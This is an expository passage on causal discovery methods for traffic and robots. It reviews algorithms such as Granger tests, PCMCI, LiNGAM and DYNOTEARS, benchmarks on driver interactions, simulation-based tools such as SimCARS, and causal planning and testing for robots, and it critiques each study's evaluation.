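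Another way to find the direction is to assume that the noise does not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a lead car's change in speed, L, is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The follower's change is F = L + e, where e is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of L, so F is −2, 0 or 2. If an analyst predicts F from L, the error is e, which has the same distribution whatever L is. If the analyst predicts L from F, the best straight line is L = F/2, and the error is zero when F is 2 or −2 but +1 or −1 when F is 0. The size of the error depends on F, which shows that this direction is wrong. With Gaussian noise, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so the analyst could not use this test to tell them apart.

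### Four ways to link a lead car and its follower

Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, tested causal discovery algorithms on one of the simplest traffic scenarios. A lead car noticeably speeds up or slows down and its follower responds, while a third car drives independently of them. The correct graph has one arrow, from the lead car to the follower. The algorithms receive only the three cars' speeds, or only their accelerations, sampled ten times a second.

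Granger tests, named after the economist Clive Granger, treat a cause as something whose past improves the prediction of its effect. For the lead car L and the follower F, the analyst fits two regressions:

F(t) = Σ aₖ F(t − k) + ε(t)

F(t) = Σ [aₖ F(t − k) + bₖ L(t − k)] + ε(t)

F(t) and L(t) are the speeds of the follower and the lead car at time step t, ε(t) is noise, and the sums run over k from 1 to the longest delay considered. The first regression predicts the follower's speed from its own past, and the second adds the lead car's past. A statistical test then checks whether the prediction errors shrink by more than the extra coefficients would reduce them by chance. If they do, the analyst draws an arrow from L to F. The analyst repeats this for every ordered pair of cars. The unrelated car's past should not help to predict either of the others.

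In a line of three cars, this pairwise version can mistake the first car for a direct cause of the third, because the first car's past helps to predict the third even though its whole influence passes through the second. The multivariate version avoids this error by including every recorded car in the second regression and leaving only the candidate cause out of the first. Neither version can account for a cause that is missing from the data.

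PCMCI extends the PC algorithm's tests of conditional independence to time series. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), an overview of the field, calls it the most prominent method of its kind. It tests only for arrows from the past to the present. With delays of up to 2.5 seconds, each of the three cars has 25 past speeds, so the follower's current speed has 75 candidate causes. As *Causal Graph Fuzzy LLMs* (2025) describes it, PCMCI first discards candidates with no significant association, then ranks the rest by strength and narrows them down with repeated tests. In the second stage, it tests each possible arrow again, controlling for the likely causes of both variables the arrow connects.

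The second stage matters because a car's speed changes slowly. If the follower and the unrelated car both happen to speed up over ten seconds, their speeds will be correlated. Accounting for each car's own recent past removes most of that shared drift, leaving a test of whether an unexpected change in one car's speed precedes an unexpected change in the other's.

LiNGAM (Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model) uses the asymmetry in prediction errors described above. One common version uses each variable in turn to predict the others and selects the one most independent of the resulting errors. It places that variable at the top of the causal order, subtracts its influence from the others and repeats. It then removes the weakest arrows, which should eliminate any that involve the unrelated car. VarLiNGAM applies the same idea to time series. TiMINo, a related method, finds the variable at the bottom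 of the order first.

DYNOTEARS gives each possible set of arrows a score and searches for the best one. It predicts every car's speed from the past speeds of all three, using one coefficient for each pair of cars and each delay, 225 in all if the longest delay is 2.5 seconds. It then minimises

average squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' sizes)

where λ sets the price of a coefficient. A coefficient that hardly improves the predictions costs more than it saves, so the optimisation pushes it towards zero. The algorithm draws an arrow from the lead car to the follower if any of the coefficients connecting them remains above a threshold, which Howard and Kunze set at 0.01.

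All four approaches leave people to choose the variables, the longest delay and a threshold for keeping an arrow. The versions tested also mostly assumed linear relationships. Howard and Kunze tried a more flexible independence test with PCMCI, but each run took almost half an hour, far too long for use in a moving car.

### The 2023 benchmark

Howard and Kunze compared ten methods on three sets of scenes. For the first set, they searched by hand through scenes from more than a thousand hours of driving, recorded by Lyft with 20 autonomous vehicles in Palo Alto, California, and found 50 in which a car visibly responded to the one ahead. The second set came from highD, the drone recordings of German motorways that Howard and Kunze later used for their crash analysis. A program searched these recordings for pairs of cars in the same lane with a sufficient change in speed, then picked a third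 car from another lane, which produced 3,395 scenes.

The third set was synthetic, with 200 scenes of 50 to 70 seconds each. The lead car changed speed 12 times in each scene. A simple controller drove the follower, with a fixed target time gap and a constant reaction delay of half a second.

Howard and Kunze scored each graph with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the drawn arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct arrows that the method drew:

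F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct arrows drawn, FP the number of wrong arrows drawn and FN the number of correct arrows missed. A perfect graph scores 1, and a graph without the correct arrow scores 0. Howard and Kunze averaged the score over all scenes.

| Approach | Methods tested | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Granger | pairwise, multivariate, NAVAR, TCDF | multivariate among the best three; NAVAR competitive; pairwise weak; TCDF failed almost everywhere |
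| Conditional independence | PCMCI, tsFCI | PCMCI competitive; tsFCI weak |
| Noise-based | TiMINo, VarLiNGAM | TiMINo among the best three; VarLiNGAM failed almost everywhere |
| Score-based | DYNOTEARS | among the best three |
| Based on changes over time | CD-NOD | weak |

NAVAR and TCDF replace the Granger regressions with neural networks. CD-NOD tries to use changes in the relationships between variables as evidence about direction.

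On the synthetic scenes, the multivariate Granger test and TiMINo came close to an F1 score of 1.0. On real traffic, the best score was about 0.565, from DYNOTEARS, which Howard and Kunze call clearly unacceptable for autonomous driving. Even that score is optimistic, because they reported each method's result at the settings that worked best on that set of scenes, and a car on the road would not have the correct answers needed to choose settings this way.

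A method that always identified the lead car and its follower, but drew arrows between them in both directions, would have beaten every algorithm in the benchmark on real traffic, where the best score was 0.565. The formulas in the paper's appendix count a wrong arrow as a false positive and ignore arrows from a car to itself. The two-way link therefore has one correct arrow, one wrong arrow and none missing, and scores 2 / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67. The main text at one point describes a wrong arrow as a false negative, but this must be a slip, because it contradicts those formulas.

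The algorithms still did better than chance. Tossing a coin for each of the six possible arrows gives an expected score of about 0.24. A method also has to find the right pair, so it could not score 0.67 without looking at the data. That score would be easy to get, however, from the cars' lanes and positions, which the algorithms never received. Linking each car to the one directly ahead would be right in every scene, because Howard and Kunze selected the scenes by that rule.

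The causal links that the benchmark treats as correct are also a human assumption about traffic. Howard and Kunze defend them by arguing that a follower would hit a braking leader if it did not respond, and could not safely drive faster than the leader unless the leader sped up. That is reasonable, but nobody verified the causes in each of the 3,395 motorway scenes. Traffic in neighbouring lanes may slow down together because of congestion further ahead. If an algorithm linked the car assumed to be independent to the others in such a scene, it would have found a real correlation with a hidden cause, but the benchmark would count the link as a mistake.

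A different answer key could reverse the ranking of two graphs. For example, a follower might influence the leader by tailgating. If the key therefore counted the two cars as affecting each other, the two-way link would score 1.0 instead of 0.67, and the single arrow would score 0.67 instead of 1.0, even though the cars' movements would be the same.

### Why real traffic is harder

Howard and Kunze offer two main explanations for the drop. The first is causal sparsity, their term for having too few causal events in each scene. Their real scenes typically last 30 seconds or less, and the follower has to respond to the lead car's actions a few times at most. For the rest of the scene, both cars may hold a steady speed, which provides almost no evidence of whether one would react to the other.

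The shortest scenes last ten seconds, or 100 samples. A regression that looks back 25 samples can predict only 75 of them. At that delay, the second Granger regression has 50 coefficients, and the multivariate version with all three cars has 75, as many as there are samples to fit. Using shorter delays or penalising coefficients, as DYNOTEARS does, can reduce this problem, but neither adds evidence about the drivers.

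The other explanation is that drivers' reactions vary. Most of these methods assume that causal relationships stay the same throughout the recording (stationarity). If a driver responds after half a second one time and a second and a half the next, the evidence is split between two delays and may be too weak to detect at either. CD-NOD should benefit from such changes, but Howard and Kunze point out that a scene with a single causal event may contain no change for it to use.

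Both explanations are plausible, but the benchmark can't separate them because the synthetic scenes differ from the real ones in the number of events, the consistency of the reactions and the measurement noise all at once. The synthetic follower's rule is also almost linear, the kind of relationship the best methods assume. A set of synthetic scenes with only one or two events, or with varying reaction times, would have shown how much each difference matters. For the Lyft scenes, Howard and Kunze estimated speeds from positions and smoothed them over 15 samples, or 1.5 seconds. That is three times the synthetic driver's reaction time, so the smoothing may have blurred the timing the algorithms rely on.

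VarLiNGAM's failure is harder to explain, since TiMINo also relies on noise and did well. Howard and Kunze raise the possibility that the noise was Gaussian after all, which would remove the only information VarLiNGAM uses to infer causal direction.

### Later work on recorded traffic

No later work appears to have overturned the benchmark's result. *CRRL*, the 2026 recovery framework, still describes these methods as working well on synthetic convoys and worse on real data. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), Howard and Kunze themselves turned to simulating what each driver would otherwise have done. A later paper, *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), tests whether one driver's action was necessary for another's by planning the second driver's response in two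 versions of the scene.

Other researchers have applied causal discovery to recorded traffic without knowing the true causal graph. *TraffiDent* (2024), a dataset on traffic flow and incidents, includes a case in which DYNOTEARS and PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI that also allows effects within a single time step, produced similar graphs. The graphs differed in the delay on one arrow, which the paper attributes largely to how often the sensors took readings. Agreement between two algorithms gives some protection against the quirks of either, but both assume no hidden common causes, so a hidden common cause could produce the same error in both.

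Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, run the PC algorithm on a table of events from dashcam videos. They rerun it on random resamples of the data to see which arrows keep appearing. An arrow that appears every time is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but a confounder could still be producing it. Li and Ortiz therefore offer their system as a way to generate hypotheses, not to make definitive causal claims.

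Expert constraints can make a learned graph look better supported than it is. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) checks whether its learned graph is consistent with the structure that experts imposed on it. This check is useful for catching programming errors, but it provides no independent evidence for the arrows the experts required.

### Using learned graphs to find failures

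A graph may be useful even if some of its arrows are wrong, particularly when somebody checks each suggestion drawn from it before relying on that suggestion. One such case is safety testing, where a program searches for simulated scenes that make a driving system fail. If a wrong arrow leads the program to try a harmless scene, the test wastes a few minutes of computing time.

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built Causal-Fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters scenes, runs them in a simulator and keeps the interesting ones. After each run, it uses LiNGAM to build a causal graph from 39 yes-or-no variables. Thirty-two of these record whether another vehicle occupies each section of a circle around the ego vehicle, divided by eight directions and four distances. Five describe the ego vehicle's action, such as braking or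 turning left, and two record whether a collision has occurred and whose fault it was.

For each vehicle, the program adds up the strengths of the graph's arrows leading out of the areas that the vehicle occupies. It is more likely to alter the route and speed of vehicles with higher totals. In one example, a car in the next lane has a total of 0.73 and an oncoming car 0.04. The program also favours scenes whose graphs contain new combinations of arrows, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly.

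Tang, Cheng and colleagues checked the graphs for 200 simulated scenarios with DoWhy, a software package for causal analysis, and concluded that they accurately represent the causal structure in the data, but the checks do not support so strong a conclusion. One check tested whether each graph fits the independences in the data better than copies of it with the variables shuffled. The average p-value was 0.001, so the graphs did far better than random rearrangements. But if the true graph were X → Y → Z, the graph X ← Y ← Z would pass just as easily, because both imply the same independences. The test also used the same data that LiNGAM had used to build the graphs, so a good fit was to be expected.

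The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for a second check, on conditional independence, and again treats the low value as support. If this was an ordinary test of the independences that the graph implies, a low value would count against the graph. Two further checks added a random common cause and removed part of the data. The estimated effects hardly changed, which shows that they are stable. But a random variable is unrelated to traffic, so adding one cannot reveal whether a real common cause is missing.

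The proof that LiNGAM finds the directions of arrows requires each variable to be a weighted sum of its causes plus independent, continuous noise. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 does not meet this requirement. LiNGAM will still return a graph, but the proof does not guarantee that the arrows point the right way.

Causal-Fuzzer still found many failures. The researchers tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in four types of scene, with two ten-hour runs for each type. A failure meant colliding with another vehicle or not reaching the destination.

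| Method | Average failures found |
|---|---|
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 |
| DoppelTest, which makes several copies of the driving system interact | 42.4 |
| AV-Fuzzer, which evolves dangerous scenes | 36.4 |
| Random changes | 7.5 |

Causal-Fuzzer also found its first failure sooner on average, after 32 scenes compared with 71.5 for DoppelTest, the next fastest. In the lane-changing scenes, however, it needed 69 and AV-Fuzzer needed 27. Not every failure was a fault in Apollo, since the definition includes collisions that other vehicles cause. With two runs per type of scene, the averages could shift noticeably if the experiment were repeated.

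The researchers then removed parts of the program to see what they contributed. When the program chose vehicles to alter at random instead of using the graph, the average fell from 98.4 to 52.6. When it stopped using the graph to favour new kinds of scene, the average fell to 71.8. The graph therefore helped, but not necessarily because its arrows were causal. Vehicles close to the ego vehicle are the most likely to be involved in a collision, and the researchers attribute one car's high score to its proximity. Altering the nearest vehicles might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this.

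The paper also claims a 134% increase in the diversity of failures over DoppelTest. The increase over AV-Fuzzer, which did best of the other tools on this measure, is about 91%. The paper measures diversity by counting combinations of arrows in the graphs, which is close to what Causal-Fuzzer searches for.

### Predicting tests before running them

Giamattei and colleagues use learned graphs in CART, a test generator for driving systems. Each test has 16 inputs, such as road type, weather and the car's target speed, and CART measures the result against six safety requirements. It learns a structural causal model from earlier tests and uses it to predict what would happen if one input changed. It then runs only the most promising of these hypothetical tests in the simulator.

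They first tested whether the choice of discovery algorithm mattered. Five algorithms, including PC and FCI, each learned a graph from 50 tests and used it to predict the results of 50 others. The researchers repeated this 20 times. Every algorithm had an error between 5% and 6%, with no statistically significant difference between them. The paper doesn't report how much the five graphs differed. If they did differ, the accuracy of their predictions couldn't show which one was right.

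CART's closest competitor was SAMOTA, which predicts test results with ordinary machine-learning models. SAMOTA's predictions had an error of about 15%, although it was slightly better at ranking tests from most to least dangerous. In two-hour sessions on a driving system called Pylot, the generators found the following average numbers of safety violations:

| Method | Starting from 39 tests | Starting from 100 tests |
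|---|---|---|
| CART | 10.95 | 13.65 |
| SAMOTA | 9.45 | 8.80 |

Random testing found 5.25 violations. CART's advantage over SAMOTA was statistically significant with 100 starting tests but not with 39. In both cases, nearly all the violations involved either coming too close to another vehicle or not travelling far enough in the time allowed. No method produced a violation of the requirement to keep clear of pedestrians.

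CART also had an easier problem than an algorithm working from recorded traffic. Human drivers choose their speed to suit the road and the weather, which can confound the effect of speed on collisions. In CART's 100 starting tests, a program chose the inputs at random, so a link between target speed and collisions could not come from drivers slowing down in the rain. These starting data are therefore experimental, although CART's algorithms treat them as observations. Giamattei and colleagues show part of a learned graph in which road type affects target speed, and they warn that road type could therefore confound the effect of speed. But the tester sets both inputs. Unless the simulator ties one to the other, that arrow probably reflects chance or the way the program selected later tests, rather than how roads affect drivers.

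## Testing causes in simulation and with robots' own actions

An experiment can distinguish causal graphs that fit recorded traffic equally well, such as the three graphs that fit the braking of cars X, Y and Z described earlier. A researcher who could make Y brake 20 times, at moments picked by tossing a coin, could test whether Y's braking affects Z. If it does, Z should brake about 18 times, and if it doesn't, about 10 times. Luck alone would produce 18 or more only about once in 5,000 attempts, so 20 forced brakings would answer a question that a million hours of recordings can't. The moments need to be random because if the researcher made Y brake whenever traffic looked heavy, the heavy traffic could be making Z brake.

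Testing causes by experiment on public roads is dangerous. A car that brakes for no reason endangers the car behind it, and *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* rules out experiments by the vehicle because of such risks. The manoeuvres a planner most needs to know about, such as cutting into a small gap, are also the most dangerous to try. Researchers have mostly run these experiments in simulators or on slow robots instead.

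### Rerunning a motorway scene

Howard and Kunze's 2023 system, which Howard later named SimCARS, simulates how a recorded scene would have unfolded if certain drivers had acted differently. Climate researchers had earlier used a simulator in a similar way to test whether greenhouse gas emissions contributed to the 2003 European heatwave.

SimCARS first turns each car's recorded movement into a list of decisions. It looks for periods of at least a second in which a car speeds up or slows down by at least 1 metre per second, ignoring accelerations below 0.2 metres per second squared. Each period becomes a decision to reach a certain speed by a certain time. SimCARS then tests whether one decision caused another, such as whether one driver braked at five seconds because another braked at four. Because it tests individual decisions, it doesn't require, as most of the observational algorithms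 do, that drivers react in the same way throughout the scene.

To replay a decision, a simple controller computes the acceleration as

a = (target speed − current speed) / time remaining

and a two-dimensional physics model moves the cars and checks for collisions. For every pair of decisions by different drivers, SimCARS compares four versions of the scene: with both decisions, with only the earlier one, with only the later one, and with neither.

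Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The lead car slows to 20 metres per second over four seconds, and the follower starts braking the same way one second later. The gap shrinks to 20 metres and stays there. If the follower doesn't brake, the gap shrinks to 10 metres while the lead car is slowing, and the cars collide a second later.

| | Follower brakes | Follower keeps its speed |
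|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes | no collision | collision after 5 seconds |
| Lead car keeps its speed | no collision | no collision |

The follower needed to brake only because the lead car did, so SimCARS draws an arrow from the lead car's decision to the follower's. It also draws an arrow when the later decision would have been dangerous without the earlier one, as when a follower speeds up after the lead car has done so. It draws no arrow if the follower would have had to brake to avoid a crash whatever the lead car did.

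In these runs, the program inserts or removes the follower's braking itself and checks whether braking was worthwhile, so the simulated follower never reacts to anything. Howard (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions*, concedes that the relationship the program finds is therefore "not strictly causal". Setting the follower's decision from outside removes the causal link that the test is supposed to detect. SimCARS instead shows that a driver who wanted to avoid a crash would have had a reason to respond.

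A second variant of the test replaces the collision check with a score for how well things went for the follower:

R = (1 − e^(−T)) × K × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.1v))

where T is the time to collision in seconds, K is 0 once a collision has happened and 1 otherwise, and v is speed in metres per second. A car travelling at 25 metres per second, three seconds from a collision, scores 0.91. The variant takes the lowest score after the follower's decision in each run. It then adds the amount by which the decision helped when the lead car acted to the amount by which it hurt when the lead car didn't, and draws an arrow if the sum exceeds a threshold. A third variant combines this score with the collision check.

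### What the scores measure

Howard and Kunze ran all three variants on 3,396 three-car scenes from highD. The collision check had an F1 score of 0.649, the combined version 0.643 and the version based on R 0.514. The best observational method, DYNOTEARS, scored about 0.2 less than the collision check. However, linking the right pair of cars in both directions would have scored 0.67, slightly better than SimCARS. SimCARS took 3.2 seconds per scene and DYNOTEARS 0.4.

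The gap is much larger in Howard's thesis, where the collision check scores 0.837, DYNOTEARS 0.197 and random guessing 0.110. (The text of the same chapter gives the collision check's best score as 0.851.) The scoring on these recordings ignores the direction of links, and the scenes contain several unrelated cars, which lowers the score of any method that draws too many links. DYNOTEARS found the true link in 80% of scenes, but only about 12% of the links it drew were right. For the collision check, both figures were close to 90%. These scores don't show an improvement on the 2023 ones, because the task had changed.

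Unlike the observational methods, SimCARS also had data on the cars' positions and sizes. Its high score also partly reflects an assumption it shares with the correct answers. Those answers rest on the argument that a follower who ignored a braking leader would hit it, and SimCARS's collision check tests for exactly that.

People supplied most of what produces the arrow between the two cars, though they didn't draw the arrow itself. They decided that drivers choose target speeds, wrote the controller and the physics, set the thresholds, and assumed that drivers act to avoid collisions. The recording determines only which cars these assumptions connect in a particular scene. The assumptions don't cover a driver who slows out of courtesy to let someone merge, or a cautious driver 100 metres behind a braking car if the recording ends before the simulated crash.

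Howard found that the richer score performed worse than the simple collision check, and suggests that the score may not reflect how drivers' motives vary. His second version of SimCARS estimates each driver's priorities from the scene and uses the structural causal model of a whole vehicle described earlier. He reports that it performs about as well as the first version and can represent more.

A fully simulated scene would avoid the problem with the answer key, because the programmer knows the causes. *CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents a driving simulator for developing causal discovery and counterfactual methods, in which researchers can vary confounders systematically. An algorithm that does well there has recovered the rules of the simulated traffic, but real drivers may not follow the same rules.

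### Robots that act to find out

An indoor robot can experiment more freely than a car because it moves slowly. The simulated corridor robot that flashes a light to ask pedestrians to step aside was already experimenting in part. Whenever people and suitcases left too little room, Baldo and colleagues had it flash at random with a probability of 0.65. In runs with suitcases, it signalled 19 times out of 29 (66%), as expected if the suitcases always made the passage count as blocked. If they did, those runs amount to a small randomised experiment. The robot never signalled when the passage was clear, so the data contain no information about the effect of a signal there. Baldo and colleagues suggest that it should occasionally signal anyway. Their pedestrians were also unusually helpful, because the program made all of them obey the light.

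A robot can also use experiments to learn what to ignore. In 2021, Lee, Zhao and colleagues published CREST, a method for robots that handle objects. As Baldo and colleagues summarise it, the robot changes conditions in an approximate internal simulator to find out which variables affect the outcome of a task, then trains its policy (the rule that chooses its actions) on those variables alone. These policies needed less training data and worked better when conditions changed. If a block's colour doesn't affect whether the robot can push it, the policy never receives the colour, so it can't come to depend on it. An engineer does the same by leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram, but here the evidence comes from the simulator. If the simulator's physics is the same for wet and dry surfaces, the experiments will indicate that wetness doesn't matter, even if it does in reality.

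Deruz, Mahoney and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation of Robot Dynamics in Unknown Environments*, designed a simulated search-and-rescue robot that pushes objects to learn which ones move. They tested the discovery step on synthetic data. It needed about 13 or 14 observations to reliably recover a graph of an object's texture and movability, with an average of 0.3 errors per graph. When they added shape as a third variable, it needed 16. They then compared two robots in a room with 18 objects where only texture determined movability. The robot given each object's movability reached the trapped person about 98% of the time, and the other robot 76%. The comparison assumed that discovery had already succeeded, so the results don't show that a robot can learn what makes objects movable and use that knowledge to reach someone in the same mission.

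The robot's pushes also don't show that texture affects how easily an object moves. The robot chooses which object to push but doesn't change the object's texture, so it finds only a correlation. Concrete, for example, may be both rough and heavy, and sanding a block smooth would not make it lighter. The correlation is still good enough for choosing what to push, as long as the rubble consists of the same materials.

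Simulated trials can also help after a failure. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot pouring from one container into another with many combinations of fill level and container shape, and used a discovery algorithm to find the causal graph. When the robot spills, their analysis tests whether a different value of one variable, such as the width of the target container, would have made a spill less likely with the relevant circumstances unchanged. It then recommends the closest value that brings the probability of a spill below a threshold, for example 10%.

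Robots can experiment on objects such as containers more easily than on people. ROS-Causal, a 2024 framework built on the widely used Robot Operating System, lets a robot collect data on its own movements and those of people nearby, and run causal discovery on board. CAnDOIT, developed the same year by some of the same researchers, combines observed time series with data from interventions. Identifying which samples are experimental can allow an algorithm to determine the direction of causal links that observational data alone leave ambiguous.

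### From simulated crowds to real ones

*A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto, 2026) cites an earlier ROS-Causal study that learned causal graphs separately in simulation and in the real world. The study found the graphs consistent, but only in a limited scenario. If this holds more widely, a robot could learn the graph's arrows in simulation and would only have to update the probabilities in a real building.

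The researchers tested the idea with a robot that plans routes through crowds. Their model has six variables: the time slot, the location, whether there is an unexpected obstacle, the density of people, the robot's speed and its battery use. A version of PCMCI learned the causal links between them from an hour of simulated driving in each of two scenes, a conference poster session and a buffet. The researchers specified in advance that time, location and obstacles could affect the other variables but not be affected by them. The graph matched their expectations, which is not very surprising because the simulator moves its people according to time and place.

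To adapt the model to a real venue, the robot watched 20 volunteers for two minutes in each scene and recalculated the probabilities while keeping the arrows. Castri and colleagues estimate that learning everything again would have taken about two hours of recording. The planner then chose the route with the lowest total cost, where each stretch costs

distance + 10 × expected density + 5 × expected battery use

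With distance in metres, one expected person per square metre counts as much as ten metres of extra travel.

In simulation, with 200 trials per method, the causal planner completed more tasks than a shortest-path planner and a planner that keeps its distance from people. It also outperformed them in a simulated airport after a two-minute update. In a much smaller real-world test at a poster session and a buffet, the shortest-path robot tried to drive through the crowd, while the causal robot took detours. At the poster session, the shortest-path robot reached 3 of 9 waypoints, and the causal robot reached all 10 on routes that were 71% longer. At the buffet, the shortest-path robot reached 2 of 6, and the causal robot reached all 9 on routes that were 59% longer. Castri and colleagues leave repeated real-world trials to future work.

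The comparison doesn't show that the robot needed a causal model, because the shortest-path robot had no information about how crowded each place usually is. In the graph, nothing affects the time or the location, so no confounder can distort the density expected at a given place and time. A table of how crowded each place usually is at each time would give the same forecast as the causal model.

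Castri and colleagues' simulated test of battery predictions better isolates the effect of causal modelling. Obstacles slow the robot down and use up battery. A robot recorded at top speed has therefore usually met no obstacles, so a forecast based on such records reflects an unusually clear path. The causal forecast uses the normal frequency of obstacles instead. It had the lower average error at all five obstacle frequencies tested, with 50 tasks at each.

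### A robot that is unsure of its own graph

The methods described so far each produce one graph. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) instead gives each arrow a probability. Its model, CADY, predicts how a robot's state will change after an action, and a planner uses the predictions to compare possible actions.

One of their robots is the Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle. Its state consists of its position (x, y) and heading θ, and its controls are forward speed v and turning rate ω. Over a short time step Δt:

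- x becomes x + v × cos θ × Δt
- y becomes y + v × sin θ × Δt
- θ becomes θ + ω × Δt

Arrows can run only from the present state and controls to the next state. Five variables in the present step and three in the next allow 15 possible arrows, and therefore 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible graphs. Without the time order, the same eight variables would allow about 784 billion loop-free graphs.

CADY estimates the arrows' probabilities without running experiments. It first trains a network in which every input can affect every output. Then it applies integrated gradients, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The technique raises all the inputs gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way:

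contribution of input i = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂xᵢ at αx) dα

where M is the network's output and α runs from 0 (no input) to 1 (the full input). If M is 3a + 0.1b and both inputs are 1, then a contributes 3 and b contributes 0.1. CADY takes cube roots, divides by the largest, and keeps the results between 0.02 and 0.98. The arrow from a gets a probability of 0.98 and the one from b gets 0.32. Without the cube root, b's arrow would have only 0.03, so this choice by the designers keeps many weak links in play.

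A second network makes the predictions. An encoder converts the inputs into the same number of internal values, and each part of the next state has its own decoder to predict it. At every prediction, CADY samples a graph using the arrows' probabilities and hides from each decoder the internal values that have no arrow to the part it predicts. A plan several steps long therefore uses several sampled graphs.

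Murillo-González and colleagues describe the model as causally informed rather than strictly causal, with good reason. Integrated gradients show which inputs a trained network relies on, and these can include inputs that only correlate with what it predicts. Also, hiding one of the encoder's internal values with the mask, as described, does not necessarily hide one input, because the encoder can mix all the inputs into each value. Even so, in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the estimated probabilities mostly matched the true graph, although one real link was given too low a probability.

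### How CADY coped with faults

The main comparison was with PETS, the strongest of six rival methods, which uses a group of ordinary networks without a mask. PETS is also far larger, with about 470,000 parameters to CADY's 24,000 in the task where a simulated robot arm pushes objects. Murillo-González and colleagues do not report these tests for CADY without its mask, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the mask rather than from CADY's smaller network and separate decoders.

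To imitate a broken sensor, they froze one state variable a tenth of the way through each trial. CADY lost 1.6% less performance than PETS on the cart and 6.1% less on the arm. With random noise in the readings, the differences were 1.2% and 13%. Using a single fixed graph lowered CADY's performance by 3.2% on the cart and 5.8% on the arm. This is the most direct evidence that sampling graphs helps, though the effect is modest.

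The Jackal's results look more dramatic. The robot had to complete two missions in a simulator while noise corrupted its estimate of its position and heading. The second mission involved climbing a steep slope. Each success rate below appears to pool 40 runs, ten at each of four planner settings.

| Noise variance | Mission 1: CADY | Mission 1: PETS | Mission 2: CADY | Mission 2: PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
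| 0 | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CADY was clearly the better model for this vehicle, but the table is weak evidence that it is more robust to noise. PETS was already failing without noise, and on the first mission it improved as the noise rose to 0.2. On the second mission, CADY's success rate fell from 68% to 5% over the same range. PETS did slightly better than CADY on that mission at 0.2 and 0.5, contrary to the text's claim that CADY had an advantage at every noise level.

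To test changed dynamics, the researchers altered the strength of the Jackal's controls partway through a run without giving the model this information. CADY's one-step predictions remained more accurate than those of every rival, including a smaller version of PETS. Its error rose by 0.010 when the turning control changed and by 0.016 when the forward control changed. The forward change had the larger effect because, in the equations, forward speed affects both coordinates, while turning affects only the next heading. A model that correctly omits arrows where there is no direct effect confines the error to the variables directly affected, at least for a single step. Over a longer plan the error spreads, because the heading determines where the vehicle goes. A heading error of 10 degrees puts the vehicle 1.7 metres off course after 10 metres.

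### What could work on the road

Learning a vehicle's own dynamics is the easiest of these results to transfer to cars, because a manufacturer can brake and steer at random moments on a closed track, as often as it likes, without endangering anyone else. But the Jackal's controls were limited to 1 metre per second, a speed at which forward motion and turning hardly affect each other. A car's tyres share limited grip between braking and steering, so a car that brakes hard on a wet bend turns less. A model trained on gentle driving could give the causal arrow from braking to turning a low probability, and the planner would then lack it in an emergency.

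Keeping the arrows and updating the numbers could also help a car that moves to a new city, where drivers might leave shorter gaps but still respond to the car ahead. The car could measure common behaviour quickly, but it would learn almost nothing from two minutes at a junction about how often drivers do something rare, such as run a red light. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 1,000 encounters, an observer needs about 3,000 encounters in which it doesn't happen.

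SimCARS can analyse recorded motorway scenes, and Howard and Kunze suggest using it to investigate accidents. City streets are harder to analyse. Howard left out the Lyft recordings from Palo Alto partly because their lane maps consist of many short segments, which made it unclear what a simulated car should do where the road divides. Drivers at junctions also respond to lights, signs and rights of way, so a test based on collisions alone would miss many of their reasons for slowing down.

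Experiments on other road users face the strictest limits. The robot in Castri and colleagues' study moved at no more than half a metre per second, among volunteers who had consented under a protocol approved by an ethics committee. Other drivers have not consented to such experiments. A car could still randomise choices that are safe either way, such as whether to signal three or four seconds before changing lanes, to learn whether the earlier signal makes others more likely to open a gap. It could not safely randomise emergency stops to learn how others respond to them.

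## Driving policies that imitate people and pick up the wrong causes

Human drivers respond to the right things most of the time, so a driving system could learn causal structure by imitating them, without a causal graph or experiments on other road users. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict an expert driver's action from the sensor data recorded at that moment. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and the driver's actions. If drivers brake for pedestrians but not for parked vans, a network that does the same will make fewer errors, so training pushes the weights towards that behaviour.

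Training teaches a policy to use anything that predicts the driver's action, whether or not it caused the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a cloned policy performs as well as the expert if there are no hidden confounders and the policy's inputs contain enough of what the expert responded to, for example all the observed direct causes of each action. In practice, extra information can make a cloned policy drive worse, even though these conditions seem to favour giving the network as much information as possible.

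### The brake light on the dashboard

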